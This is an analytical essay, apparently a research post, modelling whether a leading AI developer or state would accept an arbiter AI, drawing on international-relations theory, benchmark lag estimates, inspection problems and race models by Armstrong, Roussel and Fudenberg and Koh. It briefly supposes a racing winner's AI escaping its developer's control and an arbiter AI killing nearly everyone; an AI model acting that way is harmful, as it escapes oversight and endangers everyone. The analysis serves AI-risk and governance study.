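Scholars of international relations argued over a related problem in the 1980s and 1990s. Liberal institutionalists held that international institutions could help states cooperate even with no authority above them. Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) replied that they had misunderstood how this lack of authority, which the field calls anarchy, makes states unwilling to cooperate. A state has to worry that its partner will gain more from a deal and later use the advantage against it. Grieco wrote such a state's utility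 as

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

where *V* is its own payoff, *W* is its partner's, and *k* measures how much it minds a gap between them.

If we put this formula into Fearon's model and give both sides the same *k*, the range of settlements they prefer to fighting shrinks from *c*₁ + *c*₂ to (*c*₁ + *c*₂)/(1 + 2*k*), because each side counts the other's losses partly as its own gain. With *k* = 1, the minimum share that the earlier leader, with its 95 percent chance of victory, would accept rises from 90 percent to about 98 percent.

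Some range remains however large *k* is, and it disappears only if both sides care about nothing except the gap. Such parties would not see a disaster that ruined both equally as a loss. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) argues that all gains are relative from a bargaining perspective, since a better share of a contested good for one side always means a worse share for the other. This is true of dividing the good, but both sides can still gain by avoiding the losses from fighting over it.

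A small positional motive can also undo the effect of satiation. Suppose the satiable leader loses a hundredth of a point of utility for every unit its rival holds, and the deal divides all 10,000 units between them. At *p* = 0.99, the smallest share the leader would accept rises from 990 units to about 8,900. That still leaves about 1,100 for the laggard, which would satisfy it completely if its own needs stop at 1,000. Positional aims are a much greater obstacle to a deal when both sides have them.

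The number of parties also matters. Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) concluded that the pursuit of relative gains impedes cooperation between two actors, but much less if their situation was not already a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by cheating although both would do better if neither cheated. The effect is weaker still with more than two competitors. A company that refuses a deal because one rival would gain slightly more may fall behind all the others that sign. A contest between the United States and China is much closer to the two-actor case, where the pursuit of relative gains impedes cooperation most.

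In a 1991 article on the same debate, Powell traced the concern with relative gains to the threat of force. Relative gains matter to states when a partner could use them to its advantage in a later war, and much less when war would be too destructive to be worth fighting. If he is right, an arbiter could remove the reason for this concern as well as enforce the deal. A leader that wants superiority only because it fears attack has little use for it once it has a guarantee of safety that it trusts.

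A leader that wants prestige is harder to satisfy, although one that cares only about coming first might accept 51 percent of the resources and a grander title. No share of resources can satisfy a leader that wants to rule its rival, because the arbiter exists partly to prevent either side from ruling the other.

### Companies, states and rulers

Companies come closest to the linear description. An individual shareholder may have enough money, but the shareholders as a group can always use a higher return, and a board would struggle to justify turning one down on the grounds that the company had earned enough. But rival companies can both profit from a growing market, so their aims are less positional than those of rival armies.

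States can get enough of some things they want, such as food, health and secure borders, and a very rich state could pay for these with a small part of its income. Other aims depend on how a state compares with its rivals. Military strength is one of these for as long as the state has to defend itself, and prestige remains one even after that. Some aims can't be bought with money. Tomasik notes that offering people money to give up a sacred value tends to make them less willing to compromise, and he mentions Iran's nuclear programme as a modern case. People are more willing to give up one sacred value in return for another. A government that regards sovereignty as sacred might therefore reject a generous share of AI wealth, yet accept limits on itself in exchange for binding recognition of its borders.

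American restraint after 1945 is ambiguous evidence that a leading state can be satisfied with less than everything. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and did not use them to dominate the Soviet Union. Satisfaction with what it already had could explain this, but risk aversion, military weakness or moral scruples could explain it equally well. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one reader suggests that the United States would not have accepted an even chance of destruction for an even chance of world hegemony, and another doubts that a few bombs would have defeated the Soviet Union.

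Bostrom and colleagues argue that power usually has quickly diminishing returns for individuals. They suggest that most people would much rather have certain control over one life, their own, than a 10 percent chance of controlling ten lives and a 90 percent chance of controlling none. This is plausible for most people, but those who lead a state or a company have usually spent decades competing for power over others. Such a person might be easy to satisfy with wealth and a long life, and still refuse an arbiter because it would leave a rival beyond their control.

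## Not knowing who is really ahead

The calculations so far assumed that both parties knew the correct value of *p*, the leader's chance of winning. Real governments and companies have to estimate it from partial evidence. Small errors matter because what Forethought's leader would demand in return for its consent more than doubles between *p* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.99.

### One race, several rankings

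Public models are the easiest to compare. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far open models, which anyone can download, trail proprietary ones. This roughly indicates the gap between China and the United States, because the best open model is Chinese and the best proprietary ones are American. Raschka took each open model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and found the first day that a publicly available proprietary model had matched it. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

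The measured lag depends on the end date. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it has grown by a day each day since. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, and counting to that date makes the lag 52 days. On a different Artificial Analysis scale that Willison cites, Kimi scored 55, ahead of three leading American models on 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on 58.

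Other tests put the gap at between four and ten months. Epoch AI, a research organisation, finds that the best open models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026 on its general index. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry at Epoch AI, puts the lag in hacking skills at six to seven months in October. The UK AI Security Institute estimates a lag of four to seven months for the same kind of skill, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. A likely reason for the difference is that developers can tune their models to public tests.

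All of these figures leave out models that a lab has built but not released, as Raschka notes of his own. If American labs typically held their best models back for three months and Moonshot released its own at once, a measured lag of three months would really be six. Outsiders can't easily check for unreleased models. METR, which evaluates AI models, had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Researchers at both organisations were also unsure how to interpret much of that evidence. A lab may therefore be quite uncertain about its own position, let alone a rival's.

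The American lead looks much wider when measured by computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 percent to China. But a count of chips by country doesn't show who is renting them, how much of their time goes to training new models, or how efficient the developers' algorithms are.

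Algorithms are harder to see. One partial measure is pretraining loss, or how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, analyses figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 for 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from OpenAI's own codebase. Log-perplexity, an equivalent measure of loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the new pace, three months of progress equals about 21 months at the old one. A rival could therefore stay the same number of months behind while the gap in ability grows.

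A forum commenter in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that the jump came from OpenAI applying two years of accumulated research at once, after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. If so, the steep part of the curve partly reflects a backlog being cleared, and is weaker evidence of how fast OpenAI will pull away from here.

Loss also doesn't reflect the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from how well it does at tasks. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar loss, although they came out almost three years apart. It adds that loss also varies with a lab's data and with how its models break up text.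 Anthropic published its own loss curve two weeks after OpenAI did, but because of these differences the two curves can't show which company is ahead.

Better models don't necessarily make a country stronger in industry or war. According to the International Federation of Robotics, China installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, so China might get more factory output from a slightly weaker model than a rival gets from a better one. Armed forces keep most of their uses of AI secret, and there is no public index of them.

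Even a correct ranking on every measure would not be enough to determine *p*, because a party can be well ahead without having a decisive advantage. In an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but still failed to impose its will. Forethought's example excludes such outcomes by assuming that one side is certain to end up dominant. A leader that thinks a stalemate is likely has to lower its estimate of *p*, however good its models are.

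### The veil of uncertainty

Doubt about who will win can make a fair agreement easier to reach. Card players who agree on the rules before the cards are dealt have little reason to favour aces over kings, since none of them knows who will hold which. In *The Reason of Rules* (1985), Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan applied this idea to constitutions, arguing that people choosing a rule that will apply for a long time and in many cases cannot tell how it will affect them. Even selfish people then have reason to choose rules they would accept in any position. They called this the veil of uncertainty. Unlike John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people imagine not knowing who they are, it refers to uncertainty that people actually have.

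Oran Young applied the idea to international relations in *The Politics of International Regime Formation* (1989), which deals mainly with natural resources and the environment. States negotiating over lasting institutions often can't foresee how the rules will affect them, and Young argued that this makes them more willing to accept arrangements they all regard as equitable.

An arbiter AI would last a long time and judge many kinds of dispute, the two features that Brennan and Buchanan wanted. But a constitution's veil of uncertainty exists because citizens' fortunes keep changing. A race for a decisive advantage might settle everyone's position within a few years, and a party's current position gives some indication of where it will finish, so Forethought describes the veil over AI as only partial. The uncertainty is probably greater between companies than between countries. Mantell and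 Stewart (2026) report in an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's index in October 2026. Less than three weeks later, a newer Anthropic model had set the record. The American share of the world's computing power has not changed in a comparable way.

Forethought's model shows how much the parties can lose by learning who is really ahead before they sign. Suppose both sides put the leader's chance of winning at 0.7. The leader needs 631 units to agree and the laggard needs 16, which leaves a surplus of about 9,350. If a reliable inspection would show the leader's true chance to be either 0.95 or 0.45, with equal probability, the surplus would be about 3,690 in the first case and 9,780 in the second. The average is 6,730, so the inspection would reduce the expected gains from a deal by more than a quarter. Forethought proves that in this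 model shared news never raises the expected surplus, whatever the starting odds. Insurance has the same weakness, since two neighbours can no longer insure each other against fire once they know whose house will burn.

### When both sides expect to win

All of this depends on both sides being unsure who is ahead. If each is privately confident that it leads, an outside observer's uncertainty does not make a deal more likely.

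In Forethought's example, two sides have 10,000 units to divide. Suppose each puts its own chance of winning at 0.7. They can't both be right, since the two chances should add up to 1, but a deal is still easy because each needs only about 631 units to accept one. If each puts its chance at 0.95, each needs about 6,310 units. That adds up to 12,620, so no division satisfies both.

| Each side's estimate of its own chance | Total needed, logarithmic values | Total needed, square-root values | Total needed, linear values |
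|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 5,100 | 10,000 |
| 0.7 | 1,300 | 9,900 | 14,000 |
| 0.9 | 8,000 | 16,200 | 18,000 |
| 0.95 | 12,600 | 18,100 | 19,000 |

With logarithmic values, a deal is possible until both sides are more than about 92 percent confident of winning. With linear values, a deal is impossible if the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 100 percent, unless racing is itself costly. In Fearon's model of war, the two sides can still settle if the excess over 100 percent is no larger than their combined costs of fighting, measured as a share of the prize. If those costs come to a quarter of the prize, two sides that each see a 60 percent chance of winning can settle, but at 65 percent each they cannot.

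Agreement is easier when both sides underestimate their chances. If each side thought it had only a 30 percent chance of winning, each would accept 16 units, leaving almost the whole prize to share.

Fearon argues that sensible people with the same evidence should reach similar estimates of who is ahead, so a large and lasting disagreement suggests that each side knows something the other doesn't. In 1904 Russian leaders expected to beat Japan easily. Japanese leaders had better information about their own forces, but couldn't share it convincingly without giving away how they meant to fight. AI labs face a similar problem, because the best way to prove a lead is often to reveal the method that produced it.

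Ordinary bias could lead officials in each country to conclude that their own side is ahead, because there are so many rankings to choose from. An American official can truthfully point to chips, and a Chinese official to robots or to Kimi's scores.

### Hiding a lead and hiding a weakness

Private information also gives both sides a reason to bluff. Suppose the leader knows whether its chance of winning the race is 0.95 or 0.7, but the laggard thinks the two equally likely and can make one take-it-or-leave-it offer. The leader would accept 6,310 units in either case, leaving the laggard 3,690. A leader with a 0.7 chance would also accept 631, leaving the laggard 9,369, but a leader with a 0.95 chance would refuse that offer and race.

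A laggard that cares only about its average outcome will make the low offer, which is worth about 4,940 units to it on average. Half the time, that offer leads to a race that both sides could have avoided. A laggard with logarithmic values will make the high offer, and would risk the low one only if it thought the chance of facing a strong leader was below about 11 percent. Fear of ruin therefore makes a deal more likely here too, but at the laggard's expense, because a weaker leader receives ten times what it would have accepted.

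Because of that windfall, every leader would like the laggard to believe that the leader's chance is 0.95, so claiming it proves nothing. A strong leader needs evidence that a weak one couldn't produce, such as a scientific result beyond the reach of any public model. Such evidence reveals less than handing over the model would, but it still reveals something. For example, gw used a mathematical problem that an OpenAI model had solved and the labels on the company's loss chart to estimate how long OpenAI had taken between two generations of models.

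A strong leader may also prefer to look weak, because showing its strength invites rivals to copy it, spy on it or spend more to catch up. But if the leader hides its strength, the laggard will be overconfident and ask for more than the leader will give. The leader will therefore find it hard to protect its secrets and press for good terms at the same time.

Eagerness to sign also reveals information. A leader with Forethought's preferences would propose an even split only if it put its chance of winning the race at about 0.92 or lower, so the other side can respond to the proposal by asking for more. Each party therefore has a reason to wait for the other to propose an arbiter, even if both want one. A proposal from a third country would avoid this problem, at least until the parties had to reply.

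The exchange of loss curves in late 2026 is a small real example of a company disclosing its position in order to get an agreement. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood, but judged shared safety measures to be worth it. A suspicious rival could have read his call for common limits as a sign that OpenAI was struggling, but the figures showed the company speeding up. Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, while listing drawbacks to using loss as a limit. Each company disclosed something that labs rarely share, and neither lost its lead by doing so. However, they disclosed far less than they would by opening unreleased models to a rival's inspectors.

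### What inspection would reveal

An arbiter would need that kind of access, because it could not enforce limits on systems it had never seen. Inspection can also make a deal possible when both sides are too optimistic. If each side puts its own chance of winning at 95 percent, no deal is acceptable to both, but learning the true odds would make one possible, whatever those odds were. If both sides already agree on how uncertain the outcome is, learning the truth shrinks the surplus from a deal. A laggard in particular may be relying on the leader's uncertainty. A leader that believes its chance is 70 percent will settle for 631 units, but it would demand ten times as much if an inspection raised that figure to 95 percent.

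The "missile gap" shows how quickly such leverage can disappear. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Nikita Khrushchev encouraged them with boasts about Soviet production. In 1955 his government had rejected President Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal, under which each country would have let the other photograph its territory from the air. By September 1961 American satellites had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of these missiles, and the following month a senior Pentagon official announced that the United States was ahead. Historians often cite this exposed weakness as one reason Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962. He had gained a good deal of leverage from American ignorance, and an inspection agreement would have removed all of it.

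Leaders have their own reason to object to inspections. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also give a rival the information it needs to attack. Similarly, an inspector who learns how an AI developer's model works could pass on enough for rivals to catch up.

An AI inspector might be able to keep each side's methods secret by reporting only whether that side had complied, as *Freeing Thucydides* suggests. Hiding who is ahead is harder if the terms depend on it. Suppose the arbiter examined both sides, gave each its certainty equivalent and split the surplus equally. Either party could then work out the odds from its share, and a leader that found it had been certain to win would wish it had never signed. The parties can avoid this by agreeing on fixed shares before they admit the inspectors, because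 fixed shares keep their value as insurance whatever the inspectors find. But the inspections then come too late to correct mutual optimism before the parties sign, so this approach suits parties that are unsure who would win and doesn't help two that both expect to win.

### Whether knowing the gap makes a race safer

Information affects how dangerously the parties race as well as whether they make a deal. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that differ in capability and choose how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, the fastest team wins, and the fewer precautions the winner took, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster. In this model, the danger tends to rise as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities.

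Disaster can become more likely when racing teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own. Suppose there are two teams, and each regards the other's victory as no better than disaster. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 4, and full precautions slow a team by 1 unit. If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, both take full precautions in equilibrium and no disaster occurs. If each knows only its own, the chance of disaster is about 8 percent, because weak teams take fewer precautions to compensate. If both know everything, the chance is about 23 percent. A strong team that can't see its rival assumes it is probably well ahead and plays safe. Once it learns that the rival is only 0.3 behind, it can take no more than 30 percent of full precautions without being overtaken, and the chance of disaster in that race is 70 percent.

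The size of the effect depends on how much capabilities vary. If they range only from 0 to 1, the three figures become 50, 67 and 67 percent, so knowing the rival's capability as well as one's own does no more harm than knowing one's own alone.

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager revisited the result in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). Armstrong and colleagues had assumed that the fastest team always wins, even if its lead is narrow. Emery-Xu and colleagues allowed for luck, so that a small lead might raise a team's chance of winning only slightly. Information about rivals' capabilities then has two opposite effects. Teams cut corners when they learn that they are close, but they can relax when they learn that they are far apart, the leader because its lead is safe and the laggard because rushing won't help it win. The earlier result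 holds when the fastest team always wins, but they found that revealing capabilities lowers the risk over a much larger range of cases.

Whether publishing the gap between AI rivals would calm the race depends on how much a lead of a few months is worth. If progress is slow enough for rivals to recover, it should. If the first system past some threshold can shut out all the others, telling two close rivals how close they are may be one of the more dangerous things an inspector could do, unless the arbiter can already stop them from acting on that information.

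## The danger of racing that the winner shares

The winner of a race might lose control of the AI it has built, and such a system would threaten its developer as much as anyone else. Write *q* for the chance that a race ends in catastrophe for everyone, and keep *p* for the leader's chance of winning if it does not. If an arbiter would remove the danger, the leader does at least as well by consenting when

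u(share) ≥ (1 − *q*) × [*p* · u(winning) + (1 − *p*) · u(losing)] + *q* · u(catastrophe)

If racing carried no danger, a leader with linear values and a 90 percent chance of winning 10,000 units would need 9,000 units to give up the race. If the probability *q* of a catastrophe that leaves both sides with nothing is 0.2, the race is worth only about 7,200 units to the leader, and the laggard's prospects fall from 1,000 units to 800. A deal that removed the danger would therefore create a surplus of about 2,000 units, even though neither side minds risk. The costs of fighting create a surplus in the same way in Fearon's model of war.

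| How the leader values resources, and its chance of winning | Price at *q* = 0 | Price at *q* = 0.05 | Price at *q* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, *p* = 0.9 | 9,000 | 8,550 | 7,200 |
| Linear, *p* = 1 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 8,000 |
| Logarithmic, *p* = 0.9 | 3,981 | 2,630 | 759 |
| Logarithmic, *p* = 1 | 10,000 | 6,310 | 1,585 |

A shared danger gives a leader a reason to make a deal even if it is sure of beating its rivals, which risk aversion does not. The same is true of the leader that is satisfied with 1,000 units. With *q* at 0.2, racing is worth at most 800 to that leader, and a safe deal is worth the full 1,000.

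In the logarithmic rows, a catastrophe counts as no worse than losing and keeping one unit. Many people would consider extinction far worse. If the linear leader with a 90 percent chance of winning considered a catastrophe as bad as winning is good, it would value the race at 5,200 units instead of 7,200.

Only the part of the danger that the deal removes counts towards the surplus. If a 10 percent chance of catastrophe remained under the arbiter, the surplus of 2,000 would shrink to about 1,100. Some danger could remain because the arbiter is itself a powerful AI, and in one ending of *AI 2027* the arbiter kills nearly everyone. Any danger that the leader could remove alone by slowing down should not count either, so the value of the deal depends on what stops the leader from slowing down.

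### Trading safety for speed

The first version of *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which precautions slow a team down. A team with capability *c* that takes precautions *s*, between 0 and 1, has a speed of *c* − *s*. If it wins, its AI works safely with probability *s*. The team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them.

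Suppose both teams know that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader takes precautions *s*, the runner-up can overtake it by cutting its own precautions to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The runner-up therefore holds back only if *s* is at most Δ/*e*, and a leader that takes more precautions than that gives the runner-up a reason to overtake it. For a leader that is 0.3 ahead, halving the enmity from its maximum of 1 cuts the chance of disaster from 70 percent to 40 percent.

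If capabilities range from 0 to 4, the same change cuts the average chance of disaster in a race between two teams from 23 percent to 12 percent. With five fully hostile teams, the average chance rises to 45 percent.

The leader in this model would like to take every precaution, but the risk of losing to its rival is too great. If its lead is at least *e*, it can take every precaution without any agreement. Leaders with narrow leads therefore have the most to gain from shared restraint.

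### When only the leader would pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when two states would each choose to pause the development of superintelligence. Their model has four variables:

- the capability gap, Δ, between the leader and the laggard
- the winner's advantage, *W*, which runs from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything)
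- the cost of losing control of the AI, *C*
- technological uncertainty, σ, which makes the stronger side's victory less predictable

A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe −*C*. When *W* and *C* are both 1, a safe loss is worth 0, halfway between a safe win and a catastrophe. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where e is about 2.72.

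In the model, a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, but there is no such risk if the winner paused. Pausing means putting safety first and accepting a delay. A state that pauses can still win, so the model fits careful development better than a permanent ban. Racing against a state that pauses multiplies the racer's odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ), or about 4.5 when σ is 0.1.

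The 15 percent figure is a judgement by Roussel and colleagues. They set it above the typical forecast of about 5 percent for human extinction because, in surveys, between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of some extremely bad outcome.

The table gives the values of *C* that lead to each of the four possible outcomes, calculated from their formulas with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1.

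| Outcome | What the states do | *C* when the two are level | *C* when the leader has a 90 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.0 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Does not occur | 1.0 to 3.7 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.7 |

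Subversion matters most for a leader's consent. Suppose *C* is 2 and the leader would win 90 percent of the time if both raced. If the leader alone pauses, its chance of winning falls to 67 percent, but the chance of catastrophe also falls, from 15 percent to 5, because only a victory by the laggard is now dangerous. The leader values pausing at 0.57 and racing at 0.47, so it pauses. The laggard now has a 33 percent chance of winning if it races. It values racing at 0.18 and pausing too at 0.10, so it races.

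In this case the leader wants someone to restrain its rival. If both had to pause, the leader's payoff would rise from 0.57 to 0.90 and the laggard's would fall from 0.18 to 0.10. The leader could easily compensate the laggard for its loss. In a contest for 10,000 units, the leader would need about 5,700 to agree and the laggard about 1,800, which leaves a surplus of roughly 2,500.

A leader that is far ahead has less use for such a deal, provided it can make its AI safe by taking more care. A leader with a 99 percent chance of winning could pause alone and still win 96 percent of the time, and the chance of catastrophe would fall below 1 percent. Having the laggard pause too would raise the leader's payoff by only about 0.05. But if making the AI safe takes longer than the lead lasts, the leader still needs its rival to slow down.

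Restraint is easier when the winner's advantage is smaller or the technology is less predictable. If σ doubles to 0.2, a state gains less by cutting corners, and two evenly matched rivals can agree to pause once *C* reaches about 0.8 instead of 1.6. Lowering *W* to 0.7 has almost the same effect.

In the model, two governments make a single decision and agree on how bad a catastrophe would be. Real governments may not agree, and a laggard that thinks the danger is exaggerated will race at values of *C* that would make its rival pause. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived severity of a catastrophe is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the national AI safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. But an institute costs a government very little, so founding one is weak evidence that the government would give up a lead.

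### Pacing development to match safety

States and companies can also change speed during a race. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research can handle, rises at a fixed rate *g*, which is slower than full speed. Disaster cannot happen while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above the threshold, the chance of disaster per unit of time (the hazard rate) stays level or rises as the firm moves further past it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

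A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability advances at full speed, and shrink at rate β as its rival's does, with α larger than β. If both race, each firm's profits grow at rate α − β. If both pace, meaning that they advance at rate *g* along the threshold, profits grow at only *g*(α − β). Let λ be the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would do as much damage to the value of racing as the actual one. Joint pacing is at least as good as joint racing when

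λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

The left side is the danger that pacing avoids, and the right side is the growth it gives up. Faster safety research makes pacing more attractive because the firms give up less growth.

A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − *g*)α, because its rival does not slow down with it. In an equilibrium, neither firm can gain by changing its strategy alone. When λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not. Between that value and (1 − *g*)α, both are equilibria. Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing remains an equilibrium but racing forever does not, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

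In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1, *g* is one half and firms discount future profits at a rate of 3. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1.0, and the effective hazard is 0.9, so both equilibria exist. For two level firms, pacing is worth 0.40 per unit of current profit and racing only 0.345. Whether a firm with a small lead would slow down depends on what it expects its rival to do. Slowing down is worth 0.37 if it expects the rival to start pacing after drawing level, but only 0.340 if it expects the rival to race forever, in which case it would refuse to slow down.

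A leader that shows this kind of restraint loses its lead, because the follower keeps racing until the two are level. In the example the lead is 0.1, which a firm at full speed would cover in a tenth of a unit of time. By the same formulas, a leader more than about 0.29 ahead would do better racing forever than slowing down at once. An agreement that held both firms to speed *g* and preserved the gap would be worth 0.40 to the leader, regardless of the size of its lead. The follower would be tempted to break the agreement, since it could catch up below the safety threshold without adding to the danger.

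When the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, both firms prefer racing, so an arbiter that made them pace would leave them worse off by their own reckoning. But the firms count only lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that they would pace more readily if they also cared about the wider losses from a disaster.

### Hidden progress

Firms can pace each other only if they can see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh consider developers that keep a model secret for a time *L* before deploying it. A firm that cheats can race unseen during that time and build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which its rival cannot win back once both are racing. A longer period of secrecy therefore makes cheating more profitable.

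With the figures from the example and a constant hazard above the threshold, firms can sustain pacing if the lag in detecting cheating is at most about 0.61 units of time when the hazard is 0.9, but only about 0.09 when it is 0.6. Firms therefore need to detect cheating fastest when the danger is only just large enough to make pacing worthwhile. Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff and holds at any lag if it is above the upper cutoff. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators track their unreleased models. Inspections make restraint possible here, although in Forethought's model they can shrink the surplus from insurance by revealing who would win a race.

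*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, deals with firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the first to stop can count on the other to follow once the danger is high enough. If detection is slow, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. If the firms strongly suspect each other of being the kind that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can do harm because it encourages each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

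### Restraint and enforcement

None of these models includes an enforcer. They show when the parties gain by holding back, but not whether a leader would hand power to a jointly controlled AI. In Safe Harmony, both sides hold back without an enforcer. Where racing and restraint are both stable outcomes, each side mainly needs to be sure of what the other will do.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, makes this point with a simpler model. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get 0. A side that builds it alone gains *W* if it succeeds and loses *D* in a catastrophe. It would rather join a mutual pause than build alone if the chance of catastrophe is above

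*W* / (*W* + *D*)

A 10 percent chance of catastrophe is enough if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and a 50 percent chance is needed if the two are equally large. Above that threshold, neither side wants to break a pause that it trusts the other to keep, so the post concludes that verification is harder than enforcement. The formula does not depend on the leader's odds in a contested race. One commenter objected that winning might mean more to individual leaders than the post assumes, since superintelligence could save them from ageing and death. That would raise *W* and the level of danger needed to make them pause.

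Preemption and Subversion are the cases in which an enforcer could change what the parties do. But the payoffs in these models leave out the risk that the enforcer fails or turns against its makers, and any loss from giving up control to it. The 2,500-unit surplus in the Subversion example is therefore the most that the two states could share.

### Whether a likely winner should race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is against the interests even of the likely winner. One reason they give is that solving alignment would prevent only one of several possible kinds of catastrophe. An AI that did what its owner wanted could still help them commit atrocities. Countries might start a war to stop a rival from getting such an AI, or people might gradually hand over so much power to obedient AI systems that they could no longer take it back. Some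 of these dangers would remain long after the race ended, so winning would not make the winner safe.

Defences against the dangers of AI include laws, treaties and more resilient institutions, and better AI can speed these up only so much. Racing also undermines technical safety research. A test that shows a model to be dangerous is of little use if competitive pressure keeps the developer from holding the model back. And if racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

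Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. The winner might need to be many generations ahead instead of one, and a rival could catch up by stealing its model or use sabotage to stop its progress.

They summarise the argument with payoffs for two equal powers. In the version that favours racing, racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2 and holding back alone 0. Each side then does better by racing, whatever the other does. After adding the dangers and the doubts about a decisive advantage, they reduce a mutual race to 1 and racing alone to 3. They also raise mutual restraint to 5 because of the benefits they expect from cooperation. Each side then prefers restraint as long as the other also holds back.

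The last change is the least secure, because someone who expects to win a decisive advantage could accept everything Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue about danger and still value racing alone above mutual restraint. They also give the two powers identical payoffs, so their argument applies less well to a leader with much better odds than its rival. They decline to say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race, replying that nobody has such certainty and that a country which races makes its rival more likely to race too.

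Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers may need the most capable models, both to study and to use as assistants, so slowing AI down would also slow safety research. Fudenberg and Koh's model rules this out by holding *g* fixed. If *g* fell whenever firms slowed down, pacing would sacrifice more growth, and safety might never catch up. Neither side has settled how much safety research depends on the newest models, which is probably the most important factual question in this dispute.

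A second argument for racing is that a large lead gives the leader room to work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that an international safety treaty seemed "fanciful" to him. He wanted the United States to build a comfortable lead and, at the critical moment, use part of it for safety. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the passage about a treaty to dispute it. But both the Δ/*e* formula and the example of the leader with a 99 percent chance of winning support his argument, since a leader that is far enough ahead can be careful alone.

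But the plan requires the leader to race first to build its lead, and its rivals may speed up in response. The leader must also be willing to slow down later, and its lead must last as long as the safety work does. On public measures in late 2026, the best Chinese open model trailed the best American models by only a few months. A lead of that size is long enough for a leader that needs an extra month to make its AI safe, but a leader that needs two years has a much stronger reason to want its rival under the same limits.

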